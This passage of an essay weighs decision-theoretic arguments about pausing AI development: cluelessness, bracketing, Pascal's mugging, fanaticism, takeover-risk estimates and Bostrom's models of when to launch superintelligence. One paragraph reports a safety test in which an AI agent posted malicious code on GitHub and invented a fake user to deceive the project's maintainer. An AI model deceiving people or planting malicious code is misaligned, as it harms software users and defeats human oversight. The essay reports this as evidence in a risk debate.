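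Clifton objected that an option can be best on one estimate and terrible on another. He gave the example of someone at a relatively responsible AI company, for whom staying might be best on one estimate, while another might count staying as a disaster and favor leaving to campaign for a pause. He didn't want support from one estimate to override other moral considerations.

### Preferring an option by degrees

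In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) argues against the demand for unanimity. He imagines an act whose expected effect could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing lifetimes of it. Under maximality, that tiny possible harm would leave you with no reason to prefer the act to doing nothing. Vinding would instead let preferences come in degrees.

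He illustrated this with a simple score, the midpoint of the range of expected values divided by half its width. A score of 1 means the act is better on every estimate, and −1 means it is worse on every estimate. A pause with an effect between −0.5 and +0.5 points scores zero. If q ran from 0.56 to 0.76 instead, the effect would be between −0.2 and +0.8 points, and the score would be 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Vinding could then call the pause considerably better justified, while maximality would still give no ranking.

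Clifton worried that nobody knows where the range begins and ends. This is a serious problem in the case of the pause, because moving both ends by only 0.06 changed the score from zero to 0.6. Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration, and says that a vague range will give a vague score. His approach is most useful when the evidence leans clearly to one side, even if a few estimates disagree.

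### Comparing worst cases and foreseeable harms

*From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026), another competition entry, proposes choosing the option with the less terrible worst case. The essay applies this rule to AI and finds a tie between pausing and not pausing. Without a pause, companies might release a dangerous system before anyone notices what is wrong with it. With a pause, reckless developers might build the dangerous system anyway, and careful ones might release all at once everything they had held back.

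The tie is hard to avoid when the worst outcome of both options is extinction. Breaking it requires judging which option makes extinction more likely, which again depends on q. The essay suggests asking how far people could reduce the damage under each option, through testing and staged releases if there is no pause, or through new safety tools and agreements if there is one. This gives officials some useful work to do but doesn't settle which policy to choose.

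IsaacD, a shortlisted entrant, argues that we have a duty not to impose foreseeable, catastrophic harm on whoever lives in the future, but no duty to bring more happy people into existence. On his view, neither side can count the trillions of lives that might never begin, whether because of extinction, as pause advocates warn, or because of delay, as accelerationists warn. The argument would then be only about harm to people who do exist at some point, including those born thousands of years from now.

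IsaacD's best example is climate change. Scientists understand well enough how severe warming would hurt people, whoever they turn out to be, so he concludes that unchecked emissions are wrong. He thinks the danger from misaligned AI is becoming clear in a similar way. But he also requires evidence that a proposed remedy would reduce the danger, and whether a pause would do so is disputed. His duty could forbid a company to release a system it had good reason to think would kill people, without settling whether a government should halt everyone's research.

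### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Many people respond to the donor's problem by saying that the donor should choose based on the child the nets will save, since nobody knows how the nets will affect the distant future. Kollin and colleagues developed this intuition into a theory they call bracketing, in which we set aside the effects we are clueless about and choose based on the rest. In their example, this leaves a benefit of 10 from the nets and 1 from the treat, so the donor should buy the nets. They think bracketing generally favors near-term causes over attempts to shape the far future.

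Kollin and colleagues offer two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, you ask which option is better for each person, ignore everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the interests of the rest. In top-down bracketing, you look for the largest groups whose combined interests clearly favor one option. They prefer the top-down version because bottom-up bracketing can lead you to choose an option that is worse overall however things turn out. Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

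A pause is harder to bracket than a donation. An AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so we are unsure whether a pause would help or harm them, as well as future people. If we set aside the far future, the stakes are much smaller, but the change in risk still ranges from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

The bottom-up version could then base the decision on strange grounds. For most living people, nobody can say whether they would gain or lose from the pause. But a patient who will die within two years unless AI speeds up a cure clearly loses, while a worker who would lose their job to the next model may clearly gain. If we set everyone else aside, we would decide whether to pause based on cases like these and ignore the danger of extinction, the reason people proposed a pause.

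*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defended the bottom-up version and shared second prize with Vinding. It mainly argues that our reasons to help others come from individual people, so a total shouldn't override someone with a clear complaint when nobody else has one. DiGiovanni told the organizers that the essay had made him more favorable to the bottom-up version. But he still doubted that bracketing would guide many choices, since even malaria nets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

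### Effects that fade with time

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) offers another way to allow for ignorance of the far future. Its model, which Thorstad's critique drew on, compares spending on preventing extinction with spending on health care. Tarsney assumes that every year there is a fixed chance, r, of an event that wipes out whatever difference the spending made. For example, humanity might die out later anyway, or another intelligent species might take its place. After t years, the expected share of the original effect that remains is e^(−rt).

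Thorstad cited a threshold of 1.3% a century, or an r of about 0.0135% a year, below which preventing extinction is the better use of the money. At that threshold, about 88% of the effect remains after a thousand years, 27% after ten thousand, and about two-millionths after a hundred thousand.

The far future can still dominate at that rate because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If the stars are evenly spread, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving the rate r makes the benefit 16 times as large. If civilization stays the same size, the benefit is proportional only to 1/r, and effects have to last much longer to outweigh health care. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value, though on some plausible views that case relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

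He assumes in his model that the money reduces the risk of extinction, and examines how long the benefit lasts. We can't use the model to determine whether a pause would reduce that risk. If a pause could make the far future better or worse, the fading of its effects over time shrinks both the possible benefit and the possible harm, but both remain possible.

Fading can still help if the choice also has a clear near-term effect. Suppose a policy is sure to bring a benefit of 1 today and could change the value of the far future by anything from −100 to +100. The total could be negative, so the policy is not clearly good. If fading reduces the far-future effect to half a percent of its original size, that effect ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, and the total is positive on every estimate. The near-term benefit then decides the matter, even with the far future still counted.

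### What a policymaker could do

Suppose a minister must decide whether to support the pause in the example, and her advisers will say only that q is between 0.5 and 0.7. If DiGiovanni convinces her, she can't defend either choice by its effect on the galaxies. Carrying on without a pause has no special status as the default, because its long-term effects are just as unclear. She can still base her decision on her legal duties, her promises to voters, and the likely effects on people alive now.

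If she prefers to act on a best guess, she needs to judge whether the figure is above or below 0.6. She could ask for direct evidence, such as a trial of data center inspections with another country. Vinding suggests that the strength of a preference could guide how much to stake on an option and how urgently to gather more information. A minister who only slightly favored a pause might therefore fund the inspection trial before committing to a treaty.

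She could also change the policy to make failure less harmful. If a failed pause added only 1 point of risk instead of 3, the expected reduction in risk would range from 0.5 to 1.1 points. The pause would then help at every q her advisers will accept, so she could support it whether she acts on a best guess or insists on unanimity. DiGiovanni could still object that these figures leave out whatever nobody has thought of, and another redesign wouldn't answer that objection.

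## Test whether the argument would justify anything

Anyone who multiplies a cosmic payoff by a small probability can get an expected value larger than anything else under discussion. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes an example from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom estimates that an interstellar civilization could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form, and gives this figure a 1% chance of being right. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives. His own numbers give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but the correction doesn't change his conclusion that a tiny reduction in risk would be worth an enormous number of lives.

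If an argument's conclusion can survive an error of that size, people might use the argument to support almost any policy by claiming a large enough benefit. Some critics also fear that people could use it to excuse extreme acts.

### Pascal's mugging

This worry takes its name from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is larger still, although it takes only a few symbols to write. Someone who considers simple hypotheses more likely than complicated ones will give the threat a tiny probability, but not nearly tiny enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but that he could not explain what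 was wrong with the reasoning.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a reward and used smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe.

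The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Once Pascal has named a probability, the mugger can choose a prize large enough to outweigh it. The wallet holds ten livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 days, minus the one day that Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

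Pascal might have done better to insist that the more the mugger promised, the less likely he was to deliver. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue to test this reply. Pascal offers a formula for the probability under which no single promise is worth the wallet. The mugger answers that if he promises x days of bliss, another 2ˣ people like him are silently promising the same. Pascal can switch to a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but he admits his only reason for choosing it is that he doesn't want to pay.

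### A second stranger with the opposite promise

Suppose a second stranger arrives before Pascal has opened his wallet and promises him the same 1,000 quadrillion happy days if he keeps his money. If Pascal finds the two strangers equally credible, handing over the wallet is worth 100 expected days, and keeping it is worth 100 expected days plus the one day that the money will buy. The promises cancel, so Pascal should keep the ten livres for what they will buy.

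A slight difference in credibility upsets this balance. If Pascal thinks the mugger is 2% more likely to deliver than the second stranger, paying is worth 102 days and refusing is worth 101, so he should pay. If both promises were a million times larger, a difference of two parts in a hundred million would be enough to change his decision. Larger promises therefore make it more important to know which stranger is more credible, but they don't help Pascal find out.

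The second stranger is a version of an old objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that there could be many rival gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky thinks this objection defeats the wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel easily. He doubts that it defeats the mugging, because finite sums may differ slightly and a machine that maximized expected value would act on the difference.

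Hiller and Hasan think it defeats both. In their dialogue, a bystander points out that someone else in the alley might reward Pascal for refusing the mugger. Pascal had overlooked such possibilities because the mugger had drawn his attention to only one. Hiller and Hasan argue that we may set aside a remote possibility once we notice an equally likely one that favors the opposite choice.

On their view, a small probability alone is no reason to ignore something. A single car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and an even slighter chance of making it better. The two don't cancel, so the driver should count the difference. Similarly, the chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any given quadrillionth of a second is minute, but stepping back reduces all of those chances.

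Evidence about the mugger can also break the tie. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which favors paying. Another answered that someone who opens with an outrageous and self-serving claim is not a typical person. Hiller and Hasan add that anyone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a stranger's wallet. Suppose that Pascal had overlooked this, and that people with such powers are a thousand times less likely than ordinary swindlers to ask for a wallet. His probability should then fall to about 10⁻¹⁹, which makes the promise worth a tenth of a day, although the mugger can still promise more.

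An accelerationist might say that a pause could, through some unforeseen chain of events, keep humanity from ever settling the stars, and a pause advocate could say the same about carrying on. Neither has given a reason to think one outcome is more likely than the other, so the claims cancel. But if the accelerationist gives a specific reason, such as that careful companies will stop and careless ones will take the lead, the pause advocate can't answer by making up an opposite scenario. She has to show that this is unlikely, or that carrying on is more dangerous. If nobody can weigh the two dangers against each other, the problem becomes one of cluelessness.

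### The dispute over fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the principle that a gamble with any nonzero chance of success, however small, is better than any given sure good if the prize is large enough. This follows from maximizing expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

Hayden Wilkinson illustrates fanaticism with a donor who has $2,000. The donor could give it to a charity that distributes malaria nets, and this would certainly save a life. Or the donor could give it to a research group that would look for a way to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The chance of success might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, but success would allow an unlimited number of blissful lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the life, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks its opponents have to accept something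 worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the argument is hard to reject. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept. He then offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and keeps going. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

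| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The expected number of years grows almost tenfold with each trade, and after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. If you approve of the whole sequence, Beckstead and Thomas would call you reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. If you stop somewhere, you are timid, because at that point no increase in the prize could persuade you to accept a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means denying that if A is better than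 B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Recklessness also leads to Pascal's wager, because a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that recklessness is hard to avoid. If you are unsure which moral theory is right and you average across the candidates, as many philosophers recommend, then giving a reckless theory any weight at all makes you reckless.

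The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. But then the value of helping people here depends on what has happened elsewhere. If enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the total value may already be near the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost no value.

A timid person might also refuse to exchange a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas break this exchange into a thousand steps. The first gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. Every step looks like an obvious improvement, but together they amount to the exchange the person refused.

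Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, an idea that goes back at least to a letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. But any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a huge collection of minute chances, one for each way the years could go. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores the best and worst extremes of each option except to break ties. It avoids this problem, but they find it implausibly timid.

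Wilkinson's own argument concerns things that nobody can affect. Suppose the donor doesn't know how good life was in ancient India. If her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, funding the long shot makes the total value of the world's history at least as likely to reach any given level as buying the nets does, so she should fund the long shot. But if she rejects fanaticism, she also knows that she would buy the nets if she learned exactly how good life there had been, whatever the answer. A reader objected that someone who caps value might buy the nets on some answers and not on others. Wilkinson replied that this counts against the cap, since a choice between two charities should not depend on ancient history.

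He would accept Pascal's wager as a moral argument, but he suspects that even a fanatic could refuse the mugger, who is another agent trying to exploit the fanatic. He hasn't worked out how the fanatic could do this.

Tarsney argues against anti-fanaticism, the view that rational people must sometimes refuse a long shot no matter how large the prize. To illustrate his proof with numbers, suppose you always prefer a sure gain of one happy day to a one-in-a-thousand chance of any larger gain. You hold a lottery ticket that will give you 1,001 happy days whichever of 1,000 numbers comes up. A trader offers to add a day to every result in exchange for 1,001 days if number 1 comes up. You accept, because you are sure to gain a day and have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of the loss. He then makes the same offer for each of the other numbers, and you accept each time. After 1,000 trades, you have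 gained 1,000 days and lost 1,001 whichever number comes up, so you are certain to get 1,000 happy days instead of the 1,001 you started with.

Tarsney favors a middle position over the conclusion that everyone must be a fanatic. On this position, a rational person may have no preference between a long shot and a sure thing. Neither side seems to have justified a stronger claim than that.

He also distinguishes a small probability from a small change in a moderate one, and this distinction matters more for AI. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and her vote raises it slightly. Trying to prevent extinction is similar. Suppose the risk is 50% and a policy lowers it a little. A person might refuse the mugger because she ignores the top and bottom 0.01% of outcomes. But survival and extinction are both far too likely to count as extremes, so she will value the policy just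 as an ordinary expected value maximizer does, and she can still find Bostrom's arithmetic persuasive.

### How likely a takeover is, and who could prevent it

People who call the case for a pause a Pascal's mugging often mean that an AI catastrophe is a remote possibility, alarming only because the future is so large. Yudkowsky has long replied that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is tiny, and that high stakes don't make a probability low.

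Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people routinely take precautions against dangers much less likely than the ones AI researchers discuss. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots practice for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each takeoff. An asteroid large enough to destroy civilization has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth this century, and most people are glad that astronomers are looking for one. Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is one in a million or higher, though he allows that a risk of 10⁻⁶⁰ may be different.

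Recent estimates of the danger from AI are far from that threshold. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In a Toronto lecture the week before, which Wells (2026) described in *Driverless*, he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

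Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge of what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. His figures estimate the chance of a takeover, not of extinction, though he considers it reasonably likely that many people would die. The figures are still about 100,000 times Lewis's threshold for a single year.

In April 2026, before writing his essay on cluelessness, Thornley argued that this reply misses the point. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that the result will affect ten bajillion people. When you call this a Pascal's mugging, he objects that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is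 50%.

Nobody would pay him. The 50% is irrelevant because the decision depends on the chance that giving him your wallet changes the result. To show that AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging, you therefore have to show that people can make a difference, as well as that the danger is high. Thornley thinks they can, because he estimates that almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That seems to overstate their influence, which usually weakens with each introduction. A commenter added that people who might prevent a disaster might also cause one, and Thornley agreed that both chances count.

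### A donor's chance and a government's

Thornley's test gives different answers for different people. Suppose that the risk of a takeover in the coming year is 10%, as Christiano suggests, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would cut it to 8%. The two governments would be lowering the risk by two percentage points, or one in 50. Their reasoning might be wrong in other ways, but it wouldn't rely on a tiny probability.

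Suppose a campaign for that pause spends $100 million and raises the chance of a pause by five percentage points. If every dollar helps equally, a $1,000 donation raises that chance by one in two million and lowers the chance of a takeover by one in 100 million. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer says this is roughly the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey, and still thinks people should wear seatbelts. But fastening a seatbelt takes only a second or two, while the donor could have done something else with the $1,000.

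One in 100 million is well below Lewis's threshold, but he also warns against judging each small part of a risk separately. By his rough estimate, a person who crosses a road without looking has about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Doing so once a day for 80 years raises the chance to about one in five. Similarly, 100,000 gifts of $1,000 would together lower the chance of a takeover by one in a thousand. If every donor dismissed their own gift as too small to matter, the campaign would have no money.

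In another discussion, a commenter guessed that one person working on AI safety reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe by 50 in a million or less, and said that devoting a career to odds like that seemed Pascalian to him. Another replied that few people would call a lottery ticket Pascalian if it had a one-in-20,000 chance of winning and was good value. Both positions are reasonable, since someone may accept long odds when the commitment is an afternoon but want better odds before committing forty years.

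If people took every minute effect seriously, all their decisions would be about the cosmic future. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. The mugger claims no magic powers, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these effects have equally likely opposites, as the mugger's promises do. This reply is more plausible for buying someone a pint than for signing a treaty to pause AI.

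A government's argument can depend on a tiny probability in a less obvious way. The minister in the earlier example expects civilization to last 500 years but sees a 1.3-in-a-million chance of a billion safe years. For her, a twenty-year pause just breaks even if it removes one percentage point of risk. A one-in-a-hundred chance of making a difference isn't tiny, but more than two-thirds of the future she is counting comes from an outcome she considers almost impossible. The pause has about a one-in-77-million chance of saving a billion-year future. If she ignores chances that small, it has to remove 3.8 percentage points of risk to break even.

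### Probabilities without a track record

Some critics who don't think the probability of an AI catastrophe is small still call the risk Pascalian, because they object to laws based on numbers that nobody has derived from experience. Pascal needed no evidence about God to make his wager, and they think people do the same when they guess a probability for AI, multiply it by the size of the future and ask for legislation. Quoting a higher guess from a more eminent researcher doesn't answer this objection.

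Christiano does offer evidence. In his Toronto lecture, he described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then created a fake user to persuade the human in charge of the project to accept it. This is good evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive people to complete a task, but it doesn't show whether the yearly risk of a takeover is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

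A reader of Lewis's essay suggested that even a tiny probability is not Pascalian if it is well grounded in evidence. If astronomers calculated from long observation that a new asteroid search had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, it could be reasonable to pay for it. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is different because he made it up on the spot, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion.

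Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that the less reliable an estimate is, the closer we should pull it toward what similar efforts have achieved. Suppose past projects had an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project will have an effect of X, with a standard error also equal to X. If the past effects and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is X / (1 + X²). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, larger claims lead to lower combined estimates, so on these assumptions Pascal should expect less from the mugger as the promised reward grows.

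This result depends on the bell curve, which makes an effect of 1,000 practically impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. The curve is a fair starting point for village health projects, but whether it is fair for AI depends on whether AI belongs with the technologies people have survived so far, which accelerationists and pause advocates dispute.

The complaint also applies to both sides. No track record supports the claim that a pause would lead to a permanent dictatorship, or the claim that the danger of a takeover is below 0.1%. A government that takes the complaint seriously can work with a wide range of estimates. If the yearly risk is between 1% and 30%, and a pause would remove a fifth of it, the pause would lower the risk by 0.2 to 6 percentage points. That is a poor estimate, but even its lower end is a reduction of one in 500. The government should worry more about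 whether the pause would remove any risk at all.

### Two questions to ask of a cosmic argument

A reader can test an argument by checking whether it still works when its largest number is made a million times smaller. Bostrom's mugger would then be promising a trillion happy days, and at Pascal's odds the offer would be worth a ten-thousandth of a day. The mugger could fix this by promising more days, but readers have reason to distrust an argument that can be fixed just by adding zeros.

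Testing an argument for a pause means shortening the assumed future, here from a billion years to a thousand, because the value of each year cancels out. If the chance of a good future is 90%, a two-year pause now must raise that chance by about 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile. An advocate who expects a gain of one point still has a case, but one who expects a gain of a millionth of a point has a case with the billion-year future and not with the thousand-year one.

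An argument that fails this test may still be sound, since many good reasons for voting in a national election would fail it too. But its advocate then needs a probability estimate as well founded as the astronomers'.

The test is too weak for an argument that relies on a number as large as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, which would survive four such cuts in a row. In that case it is more useful to ask whether the other side could use the argument unchanged. Someone who says that a project lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has to explain how they know it doesn't raise the risk by the same amount. Similarly, if even a small chance of losing the galaxies outweighs every present interest, that can justify pressing ahead as well as it justifies pausing, depending on which the speaker fears more. Speyer points out that a stranger who offers utopia relies on the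 same logic as one who threatens disaster.

Christiano's argument for a pause is harder to reuse as an argument against one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take at least some months. He says that unsophisticated intruders recently got enough access to OpenAI and Anthropic to steal most of their work on algorithms, and that a rival who stole it could race ahead while the companies slowed down for safety. An accelerationist can dispute how weak the security is or how long it would take to fix, but would need a different argument to conclude that the companies should speed up.

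## Remove the cosmic numbers and see what changes

Cutting the assumed future from a billion years to a thousand is a mild test of whether an argument for or against a pause depends on cosmic numbers. A stricter test is to count only the eight billion people now alive. If the argument still works then, it does not depend on the cosmic future.

In 2003 Bostrom ranked safety above speed because so many future lives were at stake. In a February 2026 paper he set those lives aside, took a person-affecting view, and asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. His answer is often "soon", even if the danger is considerable.

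### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

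(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die of the disease if he refuses a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who puts the revolver down can expect to live, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

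The 97% figure depends on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and few pause advocates want a permanent ban. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom.

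### How long to wait for safer AI

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year, one in 40 of those still alive dies, and safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. The table shows how long people should wait to maximize their life expectancy.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
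| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner. A reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a typo for 31.4.)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, an improvement of one-tenth, while 2.5% of people die that year, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's work raises the chance of success only from 95% to 95.5%, too little to make up for the same deaths.

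People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. For a cut of a tenth a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes it brief, so the longest waits come in between.

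A 19% chance of killing everyone is a lot to accept, and Bostrom's more elaborate models don't reduce it much. One of them assumes that people value each extra year of life less the more years they already have, that they discount the future, and that life after superintelligence is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best time to launch superintelligence under these assumptions is after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 20.6%.

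Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years now, and 40 years are worth about 18. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, less than half the original threshold. Discounting can also lengthen the wait before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch immediately if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they discount at 3%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting adds only about two years to the wait. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because people who discount want the better life sooner.

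Bostrom's advice to hurry toward superintelligence and then pause comes from a model in which safety research goes fastest once a capable system exists. In the eight scenarios he tried, the best pause at that stage was at most 6.3 years. With an initial risk of 20%, it ranged from nothing to 1.3 years. He also considered cases where people could speed up the work before that stage. If the system would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan in one such case is to build it immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

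Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date. Bostrom supposes that a system with a given chance of causing catastrophe has the same chance of failing each test, and that people launch when the results look good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by about two years because people can launch sooner when a system does well.

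An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent became a rational gamble for humanity. In the model, selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. Binder therefore worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, presumably because selfish developers could use them to launch sooner.

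### Why a far better future barely changes the answer

Bostrom finds that, beyond a certain point, a larger improvement in life from superintelligence gives people little more reason to hurry, even if life would become a thousand times better. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, and that people discount the future at 3%. The first three waits are Bostrom's, and the last two follow from his formula.

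| Quality of life after superintelligence (today = 1) | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 years |
| 2 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.6 years |

The last two waits differ by about two days. Once the life ahead is worth far more than the years spent waiting, those years hardly count, and people should maximize their chance of reaching that life. Making it another ten times better makes dying during the wait ten times worse, but it does the same for dying in a failed launch. The number of stars canceled out of the cosmic calculation for the same reason.

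Longer lives make little difference either. A reader complained that Bostrom had chosen a lifespan of 1,400 years to get interesting tables, and that with a million or a billion years, launching immediately would have been best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that in his fuller models, waiting would still be best in many cases if people could live for a billion years. In his simplest timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth a year, longer lives shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

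The death rate before launch matters much more, and Bostrom's figure is too high for the near future. His 2.5% annual rate would mean 205 million deaths in the first year among 8.2 billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76%. His constant rate is meant to match the average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, when most people now alive are still young or middle-aged.

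If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth a year, using the real rate in his formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The wait would be slightly shorter if the formula allowed for today's population getting older. Even so, this correction strengthens the case for a pause far more than raising the quality of life from 1,000 to 10,000 weakens it.

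### What Bostrom's critics say he left out

Bostrom sets aside future generations and "arcane" considerations such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says his results don't by themselves support any policy. He also points out that living people have conflicting interests. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should generally wait less.

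These disclaimers did not satisfy Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk. In his response, *Full speed ahead!*, he accused Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could encourage people to rush, he wrote, and then say that he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström also objected that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore what they want. His own concern for future generations, for example, has no weight in the calculation. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people, and Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

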